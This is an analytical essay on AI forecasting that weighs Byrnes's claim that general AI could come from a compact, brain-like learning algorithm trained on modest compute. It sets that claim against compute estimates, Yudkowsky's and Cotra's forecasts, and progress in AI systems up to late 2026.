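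Byrnes thinks that finding the algorithm does not require a huge search. He accepts that evolution tuned some features of the brain, such as the layout of its networks, but thinks a small team could work these out "with some trial-and-error". In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as about 100 million similar units that start out random and learn. He argues that too little evolution separates chimpanzees from people to have added much complicated machinery. He also expects that one AI design could learn many tasks without special research for each, because people with one brain design can learn industrial design or the control of a new robot.

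Whether the search is affordable depends largely on whether Byrnes is right to expect the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the training compute of language models from 2022. For Chinchilla, a leading model of that year, a thousandth is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that in two and a half days, or about 150 full-size trials a year. A university group could afford eight H100s, and it would no longer have to guess from toy models how a large system would behave. It would still have to choose its trials carefully, since Lourie and colleagues needed 256 at each model size before their predictions became accurate.

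A small group can experiment freely if full-size training needs as little compute as Byrnes believes, but it can't run even one full-size trial if training needs a data centre. Much of the disagreement about how much compute experiments need therefore comes from disagreement about how much training needs, which nobody can settle before someone builds the system.

### Evolution, childhood and the missing example

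Evolution's search for the brain's design gives no useful lower limit on the computing needed for general AI, because nobody knows how much more efficiently people can search. A common argument is that evolution needed 10⁴³ operations, which no human project could repeat. Yudkowsky answers that evolution had no foresight and that engineers can search far more efficiently, which is surely true. If they search 10¹⁵ times more efficiently, they still need 10²⁸ operations, about 250 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. If they search 10²⁵ times more efficiently, one gaming card could do the work in a few hours.

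Childhood is a better comparison for training. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, twenty years of growing up takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundred times more than Byrnes's figure of a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute. The two figures agree only if his unproven 100-fold saving is real. Without it, the same eight H100s would need almost nine months for each trial, and testing twenty ideas would take fourteen years.

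Brains provide one good reason to expect something better than today's methods. Byrnes calculates that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for language models, and he admits that he has no great explanation. Part of the difference may come from what evolution built in. But if much of it comes from a better way of learning, today's methods have a lot of room for improvement.

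The progress of language models is harder for Byrnes to account for. It has depended on growing amounts of compute, and the best-known advance in algorithms, the Transformer, was only about eight times as efficient as its predecessor in small trials. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* that different learning algorithms have different scaling curves, so the curves for language models can't be used to predict his algorithm's curve. This is a fair reason not to rule his algorithm out, but it doesn't justify expecting the new curve to be a thousand times better.

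Byrnes also has no working example. He says that dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another, and that after decades of work and billions of dollars, the simulations based on them are toys with no practical use. Critics ask why nobody has already found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he mentions wheeled suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier. Anyone who pulls a wheeled suitcase can tell that it works, but a researcher who trained the right learning algorithm with one wrong setting might see nothing impressive and give up.

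### What the systems of late 2026 imply

In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-type language models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. He also did not expect much from mixture-of-experts networks, the design DeepSeek-V3 relies on. By late 2026 AI systems had determined the exponent of matrix multiplication. The existing approach has gone much further than he expected, although today's systems also learn from rewards for correct solutions, so they are not a pure test of his guess about GPT-type models.

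In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) found that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted had not happened by February 2026, and that the large-scale approach had advanced faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra had expected the effective compute for training, which combines more computing with better algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, because computing grew by a factor of 3.6 and algorithms became three times as efficient. Yudkowsky had said that AI would arrive before 2050, either through existing methods or through new ones that impatient researchers would find. So far, existing methods have been enough to make the earlier dates look likely.

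This record supports the view that the first general AI will come from large-scale computing, but it doesn't show that a compact algorithm is impossible. Byrnes can also point out that today's systems have not passed his test. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they were far from being able to build a company alone.

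However, Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines or software libraries, and that now looks wrong. In 2025 he compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. AI systems may therefore find a compact learning algorithm too, if there is one. They might do so mostly by reasoning, with few experiments, but they would be systems that took data centres to develop. A small group could rent such a system and need little compute for its own experiments, while still depending on the experiments of others.

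Much of the argument also depends on whether people mean the first general AI or a later one. Byrnes's odds for the gaming computer assume that a few years of work have already made the algorithm more efficient. Critics say the first version will barely run on the largest cluster in the world. Byrnes answers that far more people experiment on small machines, so a start-up or university group might find a better algorithm first. AlexNet is a good precedent for his view, since it was trained on just two gaming cards. Chess supports the critics, since Deep Blue came first and home computers took about nine more years to reach Kasparov's level.

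Eight H100s can do about 9 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If the first general AI takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, eight H100s could train an equally capable system in a year-long run after eight or nine years of such progress. The wait would be longer if much of the measured efficiency gain appears only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, and shorter if the first general AI speeds up the research.
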